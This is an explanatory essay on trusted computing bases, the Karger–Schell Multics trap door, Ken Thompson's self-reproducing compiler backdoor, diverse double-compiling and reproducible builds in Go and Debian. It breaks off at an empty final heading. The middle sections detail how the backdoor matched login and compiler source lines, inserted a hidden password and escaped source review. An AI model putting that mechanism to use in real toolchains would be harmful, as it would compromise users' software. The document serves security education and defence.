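# The hidden trusted base beneath small verified components

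## The idea of a small trusted base, 1972 to 1985

The trusted base of a computer system, whose older name is the trusted computing base (TCB), is every part of the system, including hardware, whose failure could break the system's guarantee. Suppose a hospital's computer guarantees that only a patient's own doctors can open a record. The trusted base includes the program that checks the doctor's identity, the operating system kernel (the part of the operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps programs apart), and the processor that runs both. A word processor on the same machine should be outside the base, provided the kernel works correctly.

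Andrew Appel's list in *Modular Verification for Computer Security* (2016) starts with the operating system kernel, continues through network software, encryption and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and ends at the processor's logic gates.

Nobody can read all the code in a large system and be sure it is right. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have therefore hoped to make the part that security depends on small enough for people to account for every case. They now pursue this hope through verified components, each a small program with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The proof holds only if the compiler, the processor and everything else underneath work too.

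### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, some of them through terminals in unguarded rooms. No machine on the market could do this safely. The usual workaround was to clear every user for the most secret material on the machine, which was expensive. A panel studied the problem from February to September 1972, and the consultant James P. Anderson set out its conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972).

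The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account and the right to write programs. Such a user does not need to break in, because the computer will run the attack like any other program. "Tiger teams" had tried to penetrate existing systems and, as far as the panel knew, had never failed. Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, an abstract mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. If a clerk may only read a file, the clerk's program cannot write to it.

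Anderson called the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor a "reference validation mechanism", and set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can bypass its checks. It must always be invoked, because any program that skips the checks becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

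Smallness was on the list because Anderson, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), took "small enough" to mean that someone could prove the mechanism correct. Operating systems of the day had 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate their design on paper, let alone every path they might take while running.

GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635, did not meet the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call GCOS III to read a file or print a page, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting GCOS III itself as the checker would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and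 several successful penetrations had already shown that it was not tamper-proof.

Anderson also considered the layers underneath. The model assumed properly working or fault-tolerant hardware, because hardware faults had seldom hurt security in practice. The panel was stricter about compilers. Anderson wrote that the people who build security software must either certify that their compilers and linkers (the tools that join compiled pieces into one program) contain no "trap doors", meaning hidden ways around the protection, or check the output of those tools independently. To guard against trap doors elsewhere in the software and hardware, the panel required a clearance for everyone who designed or maintained the base.

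### The Orange Book

The Department of Defense turned these principles into an evaluation standard in 1983 and revised it in December 1985. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after its cover, graded systems from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). Later writers start from its definition of the trusted computing base, which Gollmann's *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (2006) quotes as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" (hardware, firmware and software) that together enforce a security policy. Firmware is the software that a manufacturer stores inside a device, such as the program that starts a computer. The trusted base therefore included hardware and firmware from the beginning.

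The Orange Book adopted the new term "trusted computing base" partly because "security kernel" didn't fit every system it had to grade. Anderson had used "security kernel" for the software part of the checking mechanism, and the Orange Book extended it to the hardware and firmware. But some systems had no such kernel, including ones whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to meet the third requirement. Although "trusted computing base" now suggests something compact, it covered all of these systems, including those where the trusted base was the entire system.

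According to the list of changes in *DoD Standard 5200.28*, the 1985 revisers added a passage to the preface about the best products, where the reference monitor is so strong that most other components "can be completely untrusted". But they also weakened a requirement on design documents by replacing "tamperproof" with "tamper resistant".

The grades did not test everything the definition covered. Class A1 required a formal specification of the design, proofs about the security policy, and ways to test periodically that the hardware and firmware still worked. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria left the correctness of the hardware, and of the compilers, assemblers and loaders used to build the system, to a section on future classes "beyond A1". It described most of what that section covered as beyond the technology of the day.

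### Trusted and trustworthy

In security, the word "trusted" is closer to a warning than to the praise it implies in everyday English. According to Gollmann, a trusted component in the 1980s was one that could hurt you if it failed, and a trustworthy component was one that came with evidence that it would not. Ross Anderson, a different Anderson from the one of 1972, makes the same distinction in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. His example is a National Security Agency employee who is caught selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on that person's honesty, but is not trustworthy.

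A trusted base is therefore a list of components whose failure could break the system's security, and putting a component on the list does not make it safer. Gollmann advises avoiding the word "trust" altogether, because outsiders will think it means a component is guaranteed to be safe, when specialists mean that the system is at risk if the component fails.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in *What Must We Trust?* (2015) that the concept of a trusted base was unsatisfactory even when the Orange Book was new. The compiler always had to be in the trusted base, although it was far too big to be trustworthy. The manual page alone for gcc, a widely used compiler, has about 90,000 words, and the code is much larger. People also overlooked other parts of the base, such as the shared file server that supplied critical files to networked workstations. By 2015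 attackers had shown that they could subvert the small computers inside batteries, webcams and disk drives, and Bellovin thought the term had come to mean whatever we have to trust, "even if we don't know what it is".

The point about the compiler is hard to dispute. Anderson's panel saw the difficulty in 1972, and the Orange Book left it for later.

### What a proof covers

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Appel gives the example of a program that should return the smallest number in a list. A weak specification requires only that the result be no larger than any number in the list. For the list 7, 3, 9, both 3 and −1000 satisfy it. A stronger specification also requires the result to be in the list, so only 3 satisfies it. A program that always returned the most negative number the machine can store could be proved correct against the weak specification.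 Appel is not troubled by this, since the weaker property may be all that the rest of the system needs. But a proof covers only what the specification states, so anyone who relies on the proof also relies on the specification.

A machine-checked proof is written in steps so small that a program, the proof checker, can test each one against fixed rules of logic and accept or reject the whole proof. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a Japanese survey from 2012, describes how this is done for an operating system. Researchers model the system as an abstract machine that moves from state to state. They state a theorem, for instance that the machine never uses memory illegally, then write a proof and give both to the checker. Whoever writes the proof can be careless or even dishonest, because the checker rejects any wrong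 step. Nothing tests the checker in the same way, so it becomes part of the trusted base.

Hashimoto and colleagues rate this method best for the range of properties it can prove and worst for the effort it takes, because people had to write the proofs by hand. That has changed. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, made with AI agents, about xv6, a complete small operating system kernel.

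### Two ways of being minimal

People who call a component minimal may mean that it has little code of its own or that it has a small base, which is everything it depends on. A 300-line program that passes through an enormous compiler has little code but a large base. Kit, the first operating system kernel whose code researchers verified directly, had about 300 lines of machine language, according to the survey by Hashimoto and colleagues. It was written for an imaginary computer, so the proof did not have to deal with a real processor.

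Published line counts usually measure small code. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) presented a way to run sensitive code in isolation while trusting "as few as 250 lines of additional code", even if the operating system and the start-up firmware are malicious. Removing a whole operating system from the trusted base is a real gain. But the word "additional" matters, because the 250 lines rely on special features of what were then new AMD and Intel processors, which the count leaves out.

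The habit continues in 2026. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) presents a security system for small Arm processors, written mostly in the programming language Haskell, and openly reports the size of the code it relies on. The project's own code is 4,548 lines. The Haskell compiler it needs adds about 10,000, and the compiler's base library adds up to 13,000 more, although the compiler discards the parts it does not use. The trusted base also depends on gcc, the C library, the linker and the assembler, which the paper leaves out "for the sake of presentation". A reader could therefore take the size to be 4,548 lines or about 28,000, and nobody worked out the full total.

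Nearly every comparable system uses the same compiler and the same chips, so counting only the additional lines is a reasonable way to compare designs, though it is a poor measure of how safe any of them is.

Definitions of the trusted computing base have drifted the same way. The Orange Book named hardware first, but the MicroHasTEE paper defines the base as the set of *software* that must be correct. So does *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about seL4, a verified operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, and the aircraft that Boeing engineers protected with it. Elsewhere, the seL4 article says that real systems have a much larger trusted base than the kernel alone, and that proofs rest on assumptions about the hardware and the configuration. It lists making those assumptions explicit as a benefit of verification, because engineers then know what to test.

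*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks C code generated from Copilot, a language for writing monitors that watch a running system (unrelated to Microsoft's assistant). The paper states plainly that the C compiler Clang is trusted. It treats the risk as modest because Clang is well tested and the generated code uses only a simple part of C. It also warns that a different compiler or different settings could change what the program does, and leaves that to the user.

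The xv6 proof goes further by covering the finished binary file. If the compiler, assembler or linker made a mistake that mattered, the proof would fail, so none of them needs to be trusted. The boot code, which starts the machine, needs no trust either. The proof still relies on a formal model of the RISC-V processor design, the software that translates this model into the proof checker's language, the checker itself, and hand-written models of memory, disk, other devices and power failure. The models were tested against real behaviour, but the paper concedes that tests cannot cover every case. The trusted base is therefore smaller, and much of it describes hardware. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) states that no proof about a real artifact is ever complete in itself, and that the trusted base is the main threat to its validity.

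### A sum with invented figures

Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the base matters more than the size of the component. The made-up figures below give the chance that each layer of an imaginary system fails within a year in a way that breaks the system's guarantee.

| Layer | Before the proof | After a perfect proof of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | 5% | 0% |
| Firmware | 2% | 2% |
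| Processor | 1% | 1% |
| Compiler | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Boot code | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Upper bound on any failure | 9% | 4% |

The chance that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are related. The sum can be too high because it counts a year twice if two layers fail in it. If the failures are independent, the actual chance before the proof is about 8.75%, so the bound is close.

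With these numbers, the kernel is the right component to prove first, since proving it removes more than half of the total. After that, a second proof of the kernel, or a rewrite that halves its length, leaves the bound at 4%, while halving the firmware's chance of failure would lower it to 3%. Counting the proven kernel's chance of failure as zero is optimistic, because a proof against a weak specification, like the one that allows −1000 as the smallest of 7, 3 and 9, would leave some of the original 5% in place.

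The numbers in the other rows may change too. Attackers choose their targets, and a proven kernel gives them more reason to try the layer below it. The malware that prompted Bellovin's essay had infected disk drive firmware. The compiler's 0.5% is perhaps the least reliable number in the table. It is a reasonable guess about honest mistakes, but a yearly failure rate means very little for a compiler that someone has rigged on purpose, which is what Anderson's panel feared.

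## The compiler backdoor that leaves no trace in source code, 1974 to 1984

Two years after Anderson's panel asked for compilers free of trap doors, US Air Force officers Paul Karger and Roger Schell described a compiler trap door that would survive any amount of recompiling. They were evaluating Multics, a time-sharing operating system from MIT and Honeywell, for a computer centre in the Pentagon. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they found its design significantly better than that of other systems of the day, and thought it good enough for a building where everyone had a Secret or Top Secret clearance, but not for open use.

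### A trap door in Multics

They reached this verdict partly by breaking in. On the Multics machine at MIT, they patched the binary (the machine instructions that the processor runs) of one highly privileged routine so that anyone who called it with the right 72-bit password could read or change any word in the most protected part of the system. They estimated that the patch took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time.

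Recompiling a routine removes a patch like this, because it replaces the patched binary with one made from the source code. Karger and Schell had first patched a different routine, but moved the trap door because Honeywell was about to recompile that routine.

They also inserted a harmless change into the software for the next Multics machine to see how far it would spread. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that Honeywell delivered the change to the Pentagon. Their report had hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error code. Changing one instruction would have turned it into a working trap door.

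Karger and Schell had already seen a way around the defence of getting the source code, reading it and recompiling everything, for which the Pentagon's contract obliged Honeywell to hand over the source. Most of the privileged part of Multics was written in the programming language PL/I, so an attacker could rig the PL/I compiler to recognise a privileged module and add a trap door to its binary without showing it in the printed listing. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so whenever someone recompiled it, the rigged version would do the compiling and could put the trap door into its successor.

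They thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, an expense a foreign agent would consider trivial. In a footnote they added that the same trick would work in an assembler, the simpler tool that turns symbolic machine instructions into binary.

Karger and Schell did not build a compiler trap door, but their warning about one reached the Orange Book. Class A1 required vendors to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control, which meant tracking every change to it. These controls protected the compiler from tampering after they began, but could not help if it was already rigged. Tom Van Vleck, one of the Multics developers, makes the same point in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, saying that having the source code was no guarantee for the Pentagon unless the Air Force wrote its own PL/I compiler from scratch.

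### A program that prints itself

Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, read about the idea of a compiler backdoor and built one. He described it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, published the next year as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report.

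Thompson built up the attack in three stages, starting with a puzzle from his student days, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This seems impossible at first, because a program that prints text it contains would have to contain a complete copy of itself, and that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

The way out is to store the text once and use it twice. An instruction in English can do the same:

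> Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows this instruction writes out the same instruction. Thompson's version, in C, starts with a long list of numbers that stand for the characters in the rest of the program. The program prints the list as numbers, which reproduces the list, and then prints it again as characters, which reproduces everything else.

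Thompson pointed out two properties of self-reproducing programs that he needed later. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with themselves. In his example, this material was a harmless comment.

### A number that only the binary contains

The next stage is about ordinary compilers with no backdoor. The C compiler was written in C, so an older version compiled each new one. C programmers write `\n` in a text to mean "start a new line", and the compiler replaces it with the number for the newline character. The compiler's source can do this with a line that amounts to "for `\n`, produce `\n`". This seemingly circular line works because the binary that compiles it already contains the number.

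Thompson showed how the number gets there using `\v`, the vertical tab, whose number is 11. In his example, the compiler does not support `\v` yet, and a programmer wants to add it.

| Compilation | Definition of `\v` in the source | Old binary, which does the compiling | New binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "produce `\v`" | cannot handle `\v` | none, only an error message |
| 2 | "produce 11" | cannot handle `\v` | turns `\v` into 11 |
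| 3 | "produce `\v`" | turns `\v` into 11 | turns `\v` into 11 |

After the third compilation, the number 11 is gone from the source, and each later compiler binary gets the value from the binary that compiled it. Thompson called this the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

Teaching the compiler in this way also affected how software spread inside Bell Labs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), Mashey, who worked at Bell Labs in the 1970s, recalls that Ritchie often added a feature to C and then rewrote some of the software to use it. Another group's old compiler could not compile the new compiler's source, so the group had to take the binary as well. Anyone who wanted the latest C therefore had to accept a program they could not rebuild themselves.

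### The login program

For the last stage, Thompson added two rules to the compiler. Under the first, when it compiled the Unix login program, it would produce a version that accepted both the user's real password and a fixed password that Thompson knew. This rule alone would soon have been discovered, because anyone who looked through the compiler's source would have seen it. Under the second, when the compiler compiled its own source, it would insert both rules into the result, reproducing their text the way a self-printing program does.

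Here is what goes in and what comes out at each step.

| Compilation | Source | Old binary, which does the compiling | New binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compiler, with both rules added | clean compiler | backdoored compiler |
| 2 | compiler, original text | backdoored compiler from 1 | backdoored compiler |
| 3 | compiler, original text | backdoored compiler from 2 | backdoored compiler |
| 4 | login program, original text | backdoored compiler from 3 | login program that accepts the secret password |

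The attacker needs the altered source only for the first compilation and can then delete it, leaving the source code clean. This self-copying backdoor is now known as the trusting-trust attack, after the lecture.

### Running Thompson's code

In March 2023, after a talk, Thompson said he had been waiting since his lecture on the backdoor for someone to ask him for the code. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked for it. In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), Cox explains the code line by line and runs it on a simulated Unix system of the mid-1970s. The file dates and the versions of Unix that the code works with place it between June 1974 and June 1975, at least eight years before the lecture.

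The whole attack is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The C code sits in the part of the compiler that reads the source line by line, and it compares the text of each line with a few fixed strings. Cox had always imagined something more elaborate, deep inside the compiler.

To find the login program, it looks for the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which encrypts the password that the user has typed. It then adds some C code to the end of that line, so that the password "codenih" opens any existing account. ("NIH" stands for "not invented here".)

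To identify the compiler's source, the backdoor searches for three lines in order. The first, `av[4] = "-P";`, is distinctive. The second, `while(getline()) {`, could occur in many programs, so the backdoor ignores it unless it has already found the first. It inserts a call to the line-checking routine at the second line, and at the third, `fflush(obuf);`, a call to the self-reproducing routine, which adds the text of the whole backdoor to the end of the source. The compiler had an option that printed the source after this stage, which would have exposed the inserted lines, so the backdoor does nothing when a programmer uses that option.

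Cox compiled the original compiler source with both the clean and the backdoored compiler. The clean one produced a binary of 10,724 bytes, and the backdoored one produced 12,918 bytes, about a fifth more. He then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system administrator with the password "codenih".

He also wrote a modern version of the backdoor for the Go compiler, removed it from the source and rebuilt the compiler. A program that should have printed "hello, world" printed "backdoored!".

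### How colleagues noticed

Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs, Programmer's Workbench, take a copy of the backdoored compiler. In *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021), a message to a mailing list on Unix history, he says that the compiler came out one byte larger when the group recompiled it, and grew by another byte the next time. The group tinkered with it until they broke the self-reproducing part. "The extra byte was my bug," Thompson writes, and he is not sure that they ever realised what was going on.

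Cox thinks that each generation added a zero to the end of the stored text. He also noticed that the story cannot be exact, because Unix at the time rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the code he sent Cox does not grow.

Mashey, who was in the Programmer's Workbench group, tells it differently. He thinks his officemate found a function name in the binary that was missing from the source. Mashey then logged in to Thompson's machine and found the hidden code. Douglas McIlroy, another Bell Labs veteran, also believes that the group found the backdoor, and was impressed because they had not been looking for one. These are memories of events more than 40 years old, and the documents don't show who is right. In both versions, the clue was in the binary, and reading the source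 would not have revealed it.

The compiler seems to have spread no further. According to rumour, a backdoored login program reached BBN, a research company, where someone logged in as "kt". Cox rejects this story because the code opens only accounts that already exist. Asked in 2011 whether he had built or distributed the compiler, Thompson replied "build and not distributed", according to an email reproduced in *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025).

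### Why reading the source is not enough

Let *c*(*s*, *b*) be the binary that comes out when the compiler binary *b* compiles the source *s*. Let *S* be the honest source of the compiler, *B* a clean binary of it and *B*′ a backdoored one. Then

*c*(*S*, *B*) = *B* and *c*(*S*, *B*′) = *B*′.

Both binaries reproduce themselves exactly from the same source. Cox's first two backdoored binaries differed in a few bytes because each contained the name of its source file, but after one more round of compilation he found no difference.

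Even a careful reader of *S* therefore cannot tell from it whether they are using *B* or *B*′. Rebuilding the compiler and checking that the result is identical, a common test for honest mistakes, does not distinguish them either, because both binaries pass.

A proof about source code has the same limitation. Even if someone flawlessly proved that the login program's C code never admits a user without the right password, the binary would still accept "codenih". Thompson wrote that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code.

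His argument does not apply to proofs about the finished binary, such as the 2026 proof for the xv6 kernel, which would fail if a compiler had inserted extra instructions. But the proof checker is also a compiled program, so his argument applies to the checker's own binary.

People can also examine a compiler's binary directly. Karger and Schell suggested comparing a binary bit by bit with the compiler's listing, which would have caught their hypothetical trap door because the listing left it out. Checking a whole operating system this way would have been slow, and the tools for displaying and comparing binaries are compiled programs too. An attacker would have to rig those tools as well, which takes more work and creates more chances for a mistake.

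### Where the attack can fail

The backdoor has to recognise future versions of the login program and the compiler. Thompson's code matches exact strings, so if a programmer at Bell Labs had renamed the variable `pwbuf`, the next login program would have been compiled without the backdoor. Changing one of the three marker lines in the compiler would have been worse for the attacker, because the next compiler would have had no backdoor and nothing in its source would have restored it.

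Cox found that the code fails on the previous edition of Unix, from June 1974. In that edition, the part of the compiler that holds the backdoor processed only files that began with `#`, and the compiler's own source files did not begin with `#`.

An attacker can look for several patterns, or for looser ones. Looser patterns are more likely to match the wrong program, though, and if an unrelated program suddenly misbehaves, someone may trace the fault to the compiler. But recognising a few releases of the login program may be enough, especially if the attacker can get back in and update the backdoor.

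The attack also makes the compiler binary larger. An increase of a fifth would be obvious to anyone who knew the right size, but a group that had only ever had the backdoored version would have nothing to compare it with. The Programmer's Workbench group was lucky that the size kept changing when the source did not. In a modern compiler of many megabytes, two extra kilobytes would be very hard to spot.

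The backdoor survives only if each new version of the compiler is built with an infected one. If someone compiles the clean source with an unrelated, clean compiler, the resulting compiler is clean, and so are later versions built with it. Defenders can use this to check one compiler against another, or to rebuild a compiler from a very small starting program.

Go's developers avoid this circularity by never requiring the compiler to compile itself. They compile each version with an earlier release, back to Go 1.4, which was written in C. Cox concludes that this process leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in the binary. That is true of the Go part of the chain, but a C compiler has to compile Go 1.4, and that compiler was itself built with earlier compilers.

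In Thompson's day the line of descent from one compiler binary to the next was unlikely to break by accident. Older compilers could not compile the latest source because it used new C features, and Mashey's account suggests that groups used whatever binary they received. The attack's weaknesses would mainly have helped someone who already suspected a backdoor.

Cox points out that most attackers don't need anything so clever. Almost nobody checks that the programs they download match the published source, and it is easier to hide malicious code in a package that strangers will install without reading.

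### Below the compiler, and the people who write it

Thompson said he could have planted the backdoor in any program that handles other programs, including an assembler, a loader (which puts a program into memory before it runs) or microcode, the instructions inside a processor that carry out its more complex operations. He expected such backdoors to be harder to detect at lower levels, and a well-installed microcode bug to be "almost impossible to detect". Replacing the compiler would not remove a backdoor from any of these.

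Lower levels probably also make the attack harder to carry out in one respect, though he did not discuss this. A compiler receives the login program's source, with its variable names and familiar lines, while microcode handles only a stream of instructions, from which it is much harder to tell which program is running. But a microcode backdoor would not have to copy itself, since recompiling software does not change the processor.

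Thompson's moral was that people can trust only code they wrote entirely themselves, and he joked that code from companies employing people like him was especially untrustworthy. Nobody can follow this advice literally, because someone who writes every line of a login program still needs a compiler, and someone who also writes the compiler still needs a processor.

The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Thompson also wanted breaking into a computer to carry the same social stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the door was unlocked.

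Trusting the people who write software is sensible, and nearly everyone does it, but an honest programmer with a backdoored compiler will pass the backdoor on without knowing it. Users therefore have to trust everyone who built an earlier version of the compiler, as well as the person who gave them the latest one. The Programmer's Workbench group had about as good a reason to trust their supplier as anyone could have, because their compiler came from the machine of a colleague who had helped create Unix.

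## Checking compilers against each other and rebuilding them from small seeds

Anyone with a compiler's source code can use a second, unrelated compiler to test whether a binary matches that source. The programmer Henry Spencer briefly described the idea online in 1998. David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, developed it into a full method called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 conference paper and then in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The dissertation gives the steps, a proof that they work and the results of tests on four compilers.

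### Diverse double-compiling

Let *A* be the suspect compiler binary, *S* its published source and *T* an unrelated compiler.

1. Compile *S* with *T*, and call the result *X*.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *X*, and call the result *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *c*(*s*, *b*) again stands for the binary that compiler *b* makes from source *s*, then

*X* = *c*(*S*, *T*) and *Y* = *c*(*S*, *X*),

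and the test is whether *Y* = *A*.

*X* will differ from *A*, even if *A* has not been tampered with, because *T* translates source code into different machine instructions than *A* does. The method does not require two different compilers to give identical output, though many readers think it does. Wheeler lists this belief as a misconception in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and prefers a *T* that produces code for another kind of processor.

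But *X* and an honest *A* are translations of the same compiler, so they turn the same source into the same binary. An honest *A* compiles *S* into a copy of itself, so *X* must also compile *S* into a copy of *A*, and that copy is *Y*.

Now suppose *A* contains Thompson's backdoor. *X* does not, because a compiler without the backdoor built it from clean source. *Y* is then the clean binary, so it does not match *A*. For Thompson's own compiler, even the file sizes would differ.

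Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only compilers that compile themselves. His dissertation also covers a compiler built by a different "parent" compiler, such as an older version. In that case the tester compiles the parent's source with *T* and uses the result to compile *S*.

### What a match proves

Wheeler stated the argument formally, an automatic theorem prover found a proof, and a separate program checked it. The proof shows that if *Y* equals *A* and certain assumptions hold, then *A* does what *S* specifies. *S* may still contain malicious code, but a reviewer can look for it by reading *S*, which is far easier than reading a binary.

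The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The compiler that *S* describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.
- *T* must understand *S* the way its authors meant it. Many compilers' source code relies on extensions to the C language, and *T* has to support the ones that *S* uses.
- Neither *T* nor the machine and tools used for the test may contain a backdoor that affects the result. *T* may contain other malicious code, as long as it does nothing while compiling *S*.

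The last assumption means that the tester still trusts a compiler. Wheeler argues against using *T* for everything because it would then become the one compiler worth attacking. With diverse double-compiling, an attacker has to rig both *A* and *T*, and the defender can choose *T* after the attack has happened, keep the choice secret or write a new compiler for the purpose. *T* can also be slow and primitive, because it only has to compile one program correctly.

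The made-up table of failure chances gave the compiler 0.5% a year. If *T* had an independent 0.5% chance of containing a matching backdoor, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000. Checking one component against another multiplies their small chances of failure instead of adding them, as stacking layers does.

The multiplication is valid only if the two chances are independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that their result concerns honest mistakes, and that two compilers are unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. That is convincing for accidents, but an attacker could rig both compilers on purpose. The compilers may also run on the same operating system, or somebody may have built *T* with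 an ancestor of *A*. The true figure is therefore higher than one in 40,000, though nobody can say by how much.

A mismatch proves less than a match. It shows that at least one assumption failed, and the tester then has to find out which.

### What Wheeler found

| Compiler under test | Unrelated compiler | What differed | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC 3.4.3 | Some instructions were too long, and two bytes held leftover data | Identical after small changes to tcc |
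| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Nothing | Identical |
| Backdoored Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Extra code that recognised a login program | Different, as expected |
| GCC 3.0.4, a large C compiler | Intel's compiler, version 11.0 | A library came from the wrong build stage | Identical after changes to the build |

In the tcc test, the mismatch came from two harmless faults. Because of a bug in how tcc handled 8-bit numbers, a tcc that had compiled itself used six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would do. It also stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes without clearing the other two. Wheeler traced the first fault only after much work, then found it was already on tcc's to-do list.

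GCC was harder to check. According to its documentation, the final build stage recompiled everything, but the build scripts reused a library from the stage before, so the finished binary mixed the output of two compilers. Wheeler's colleague first tried to check the GCC binary in Fedora, a version of Linux, but had to give up because Fedora had not kept enough information to recreate it. Wheeler therefore tested a GCC binary he had built himself. The test left out the assembler, linker, C library and operating system, although Wheeler explains that a tester can include them by treating them as parts of the compiler.

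The two Lisp compilers came from the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, who wrote one of them to carry out the trusting-trust attack. Both passed the usual test of recompiling themselves, but diverse double-compiling distinguished them, and a listing of the differences pointed to the login code.

The test therefore works on a real backdoor, though only on one in a small demonstration compiler. Two of the three compilers without a backdoor also failed at first, for harmless reasons, and a tester who has spent weeks on such a mismatch may be tempted to assume that the next one is harmless too.

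### Why two builds of the same program differ

Most of that burden disappears if builds are reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. Levsen (2026) uses this definition in *reproduce.debian.net* and has worked since 2014 to make builds reproducible in Debian, a widely used version of Linux run by volunteers. Levsen points out that even the people who compile binaries for others do not really know whether those binaries match the published source.

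Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, explains that builds of the same source can differ because build tools pick up unintended inputs. The most common is the current time, which goes into the files that the build packs into an archive. Levsen's slide on the causes lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and "all the rest".

Compilers write build paths, the names of the folders that hold the source code, into binaries so that error messages can point to the right file. A build in one person's home folder therefore differs from a build in another's. Builds can also differ because a program that does several jobs at once may finish them in a different order each time, or because a sorting routine may put two equal items in either order. The name of the person who ran the build can also end up in the archive.

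Programmers can remove these differences one by one. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) describes the usual remedy for timestamps, which is to set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a fixed date that GCC, Clang and other tools can use instead of the current time. For sorting, Go's developers copied their newest sorting routine into the compiler's source, so that the compiler would sort the same way whichever older version built it.

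### Go and Debian in 2026

Go's toolchain has been fully reproducible since version 1.21, released in August 2023. Only the source code affects the result, so a Windows laptop and a Linux server produce the same files. The Go team builds each release on both systems and publishes it only if the files match. Apple requires programs for its computers to be signed. Outsiders cannot recreate the signature because Google keeps the signing key secret, so a checking program strips the signatures before comparing. The team also publishes the results of a daily rebuild. On 19 January 2026, version 1.26rc2, a test release, passed after a run of about two hours (Go, 2026).

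Google runs those checks on its own software. Andrew Ayer, a developer outside Google, set up a separate check. By October 2025 it had rebuilt all 2,672 Go toolchains published since version 1.21.0, and every rebuild matched the published version, according to *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025).

Ayer also checked the C compiler at the bottom of Go's bootstrap chain. He compiled Go 1.4.3 from its C source, used it to build version 1.17.13, and used that to build 1.20.14. He did this with both GCC and Clang, on two versions of Linux, and got exactly the same bytes each time. A backdoor in the C compiler could have escaped this check only if it was in both GCC and Clang and acted identically in each. This is essentially diverse double-compiling, applied to a widely used toolchain, and it took little effort because the builds were already reproducible.

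Some trust in Google remains. Ayer worried at first that Google's code for stripping signatures might also strip out a backdoor, until he learned enough about Apple's file format to rule it out. Google could also send rigged source code only to his checker, so he publishes a fingerprint of every source archive the checker builds.

Debian has a much harder task because it includes tens of thousands of packages by thousands of authors. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the next Debian release, were identical when his service rebuilt them under the original conditions. The Reproducible Builds project runs a stricter test that deliberately changes the conditions to find hidden causes of variation, and 95.4% of forky's packages passed it in mid-2026. The two tests cover slightly different sets of packages, so the difference between the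 figures is only a rough guide to how much the conditions matter.

Debian also began to enforce the goal that month. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would block from the coming release any new packages that nobody could reproduce and any packages that had stopped being reproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Old packages that have never been reproducible may stay for now.

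Reproducibility helps only if somebody independent does the rebuilding. Levsen's service does much of it for Debian, and he urged his audience to set up their own services rather than put all their trust in him.

### Starting from 357 bytes

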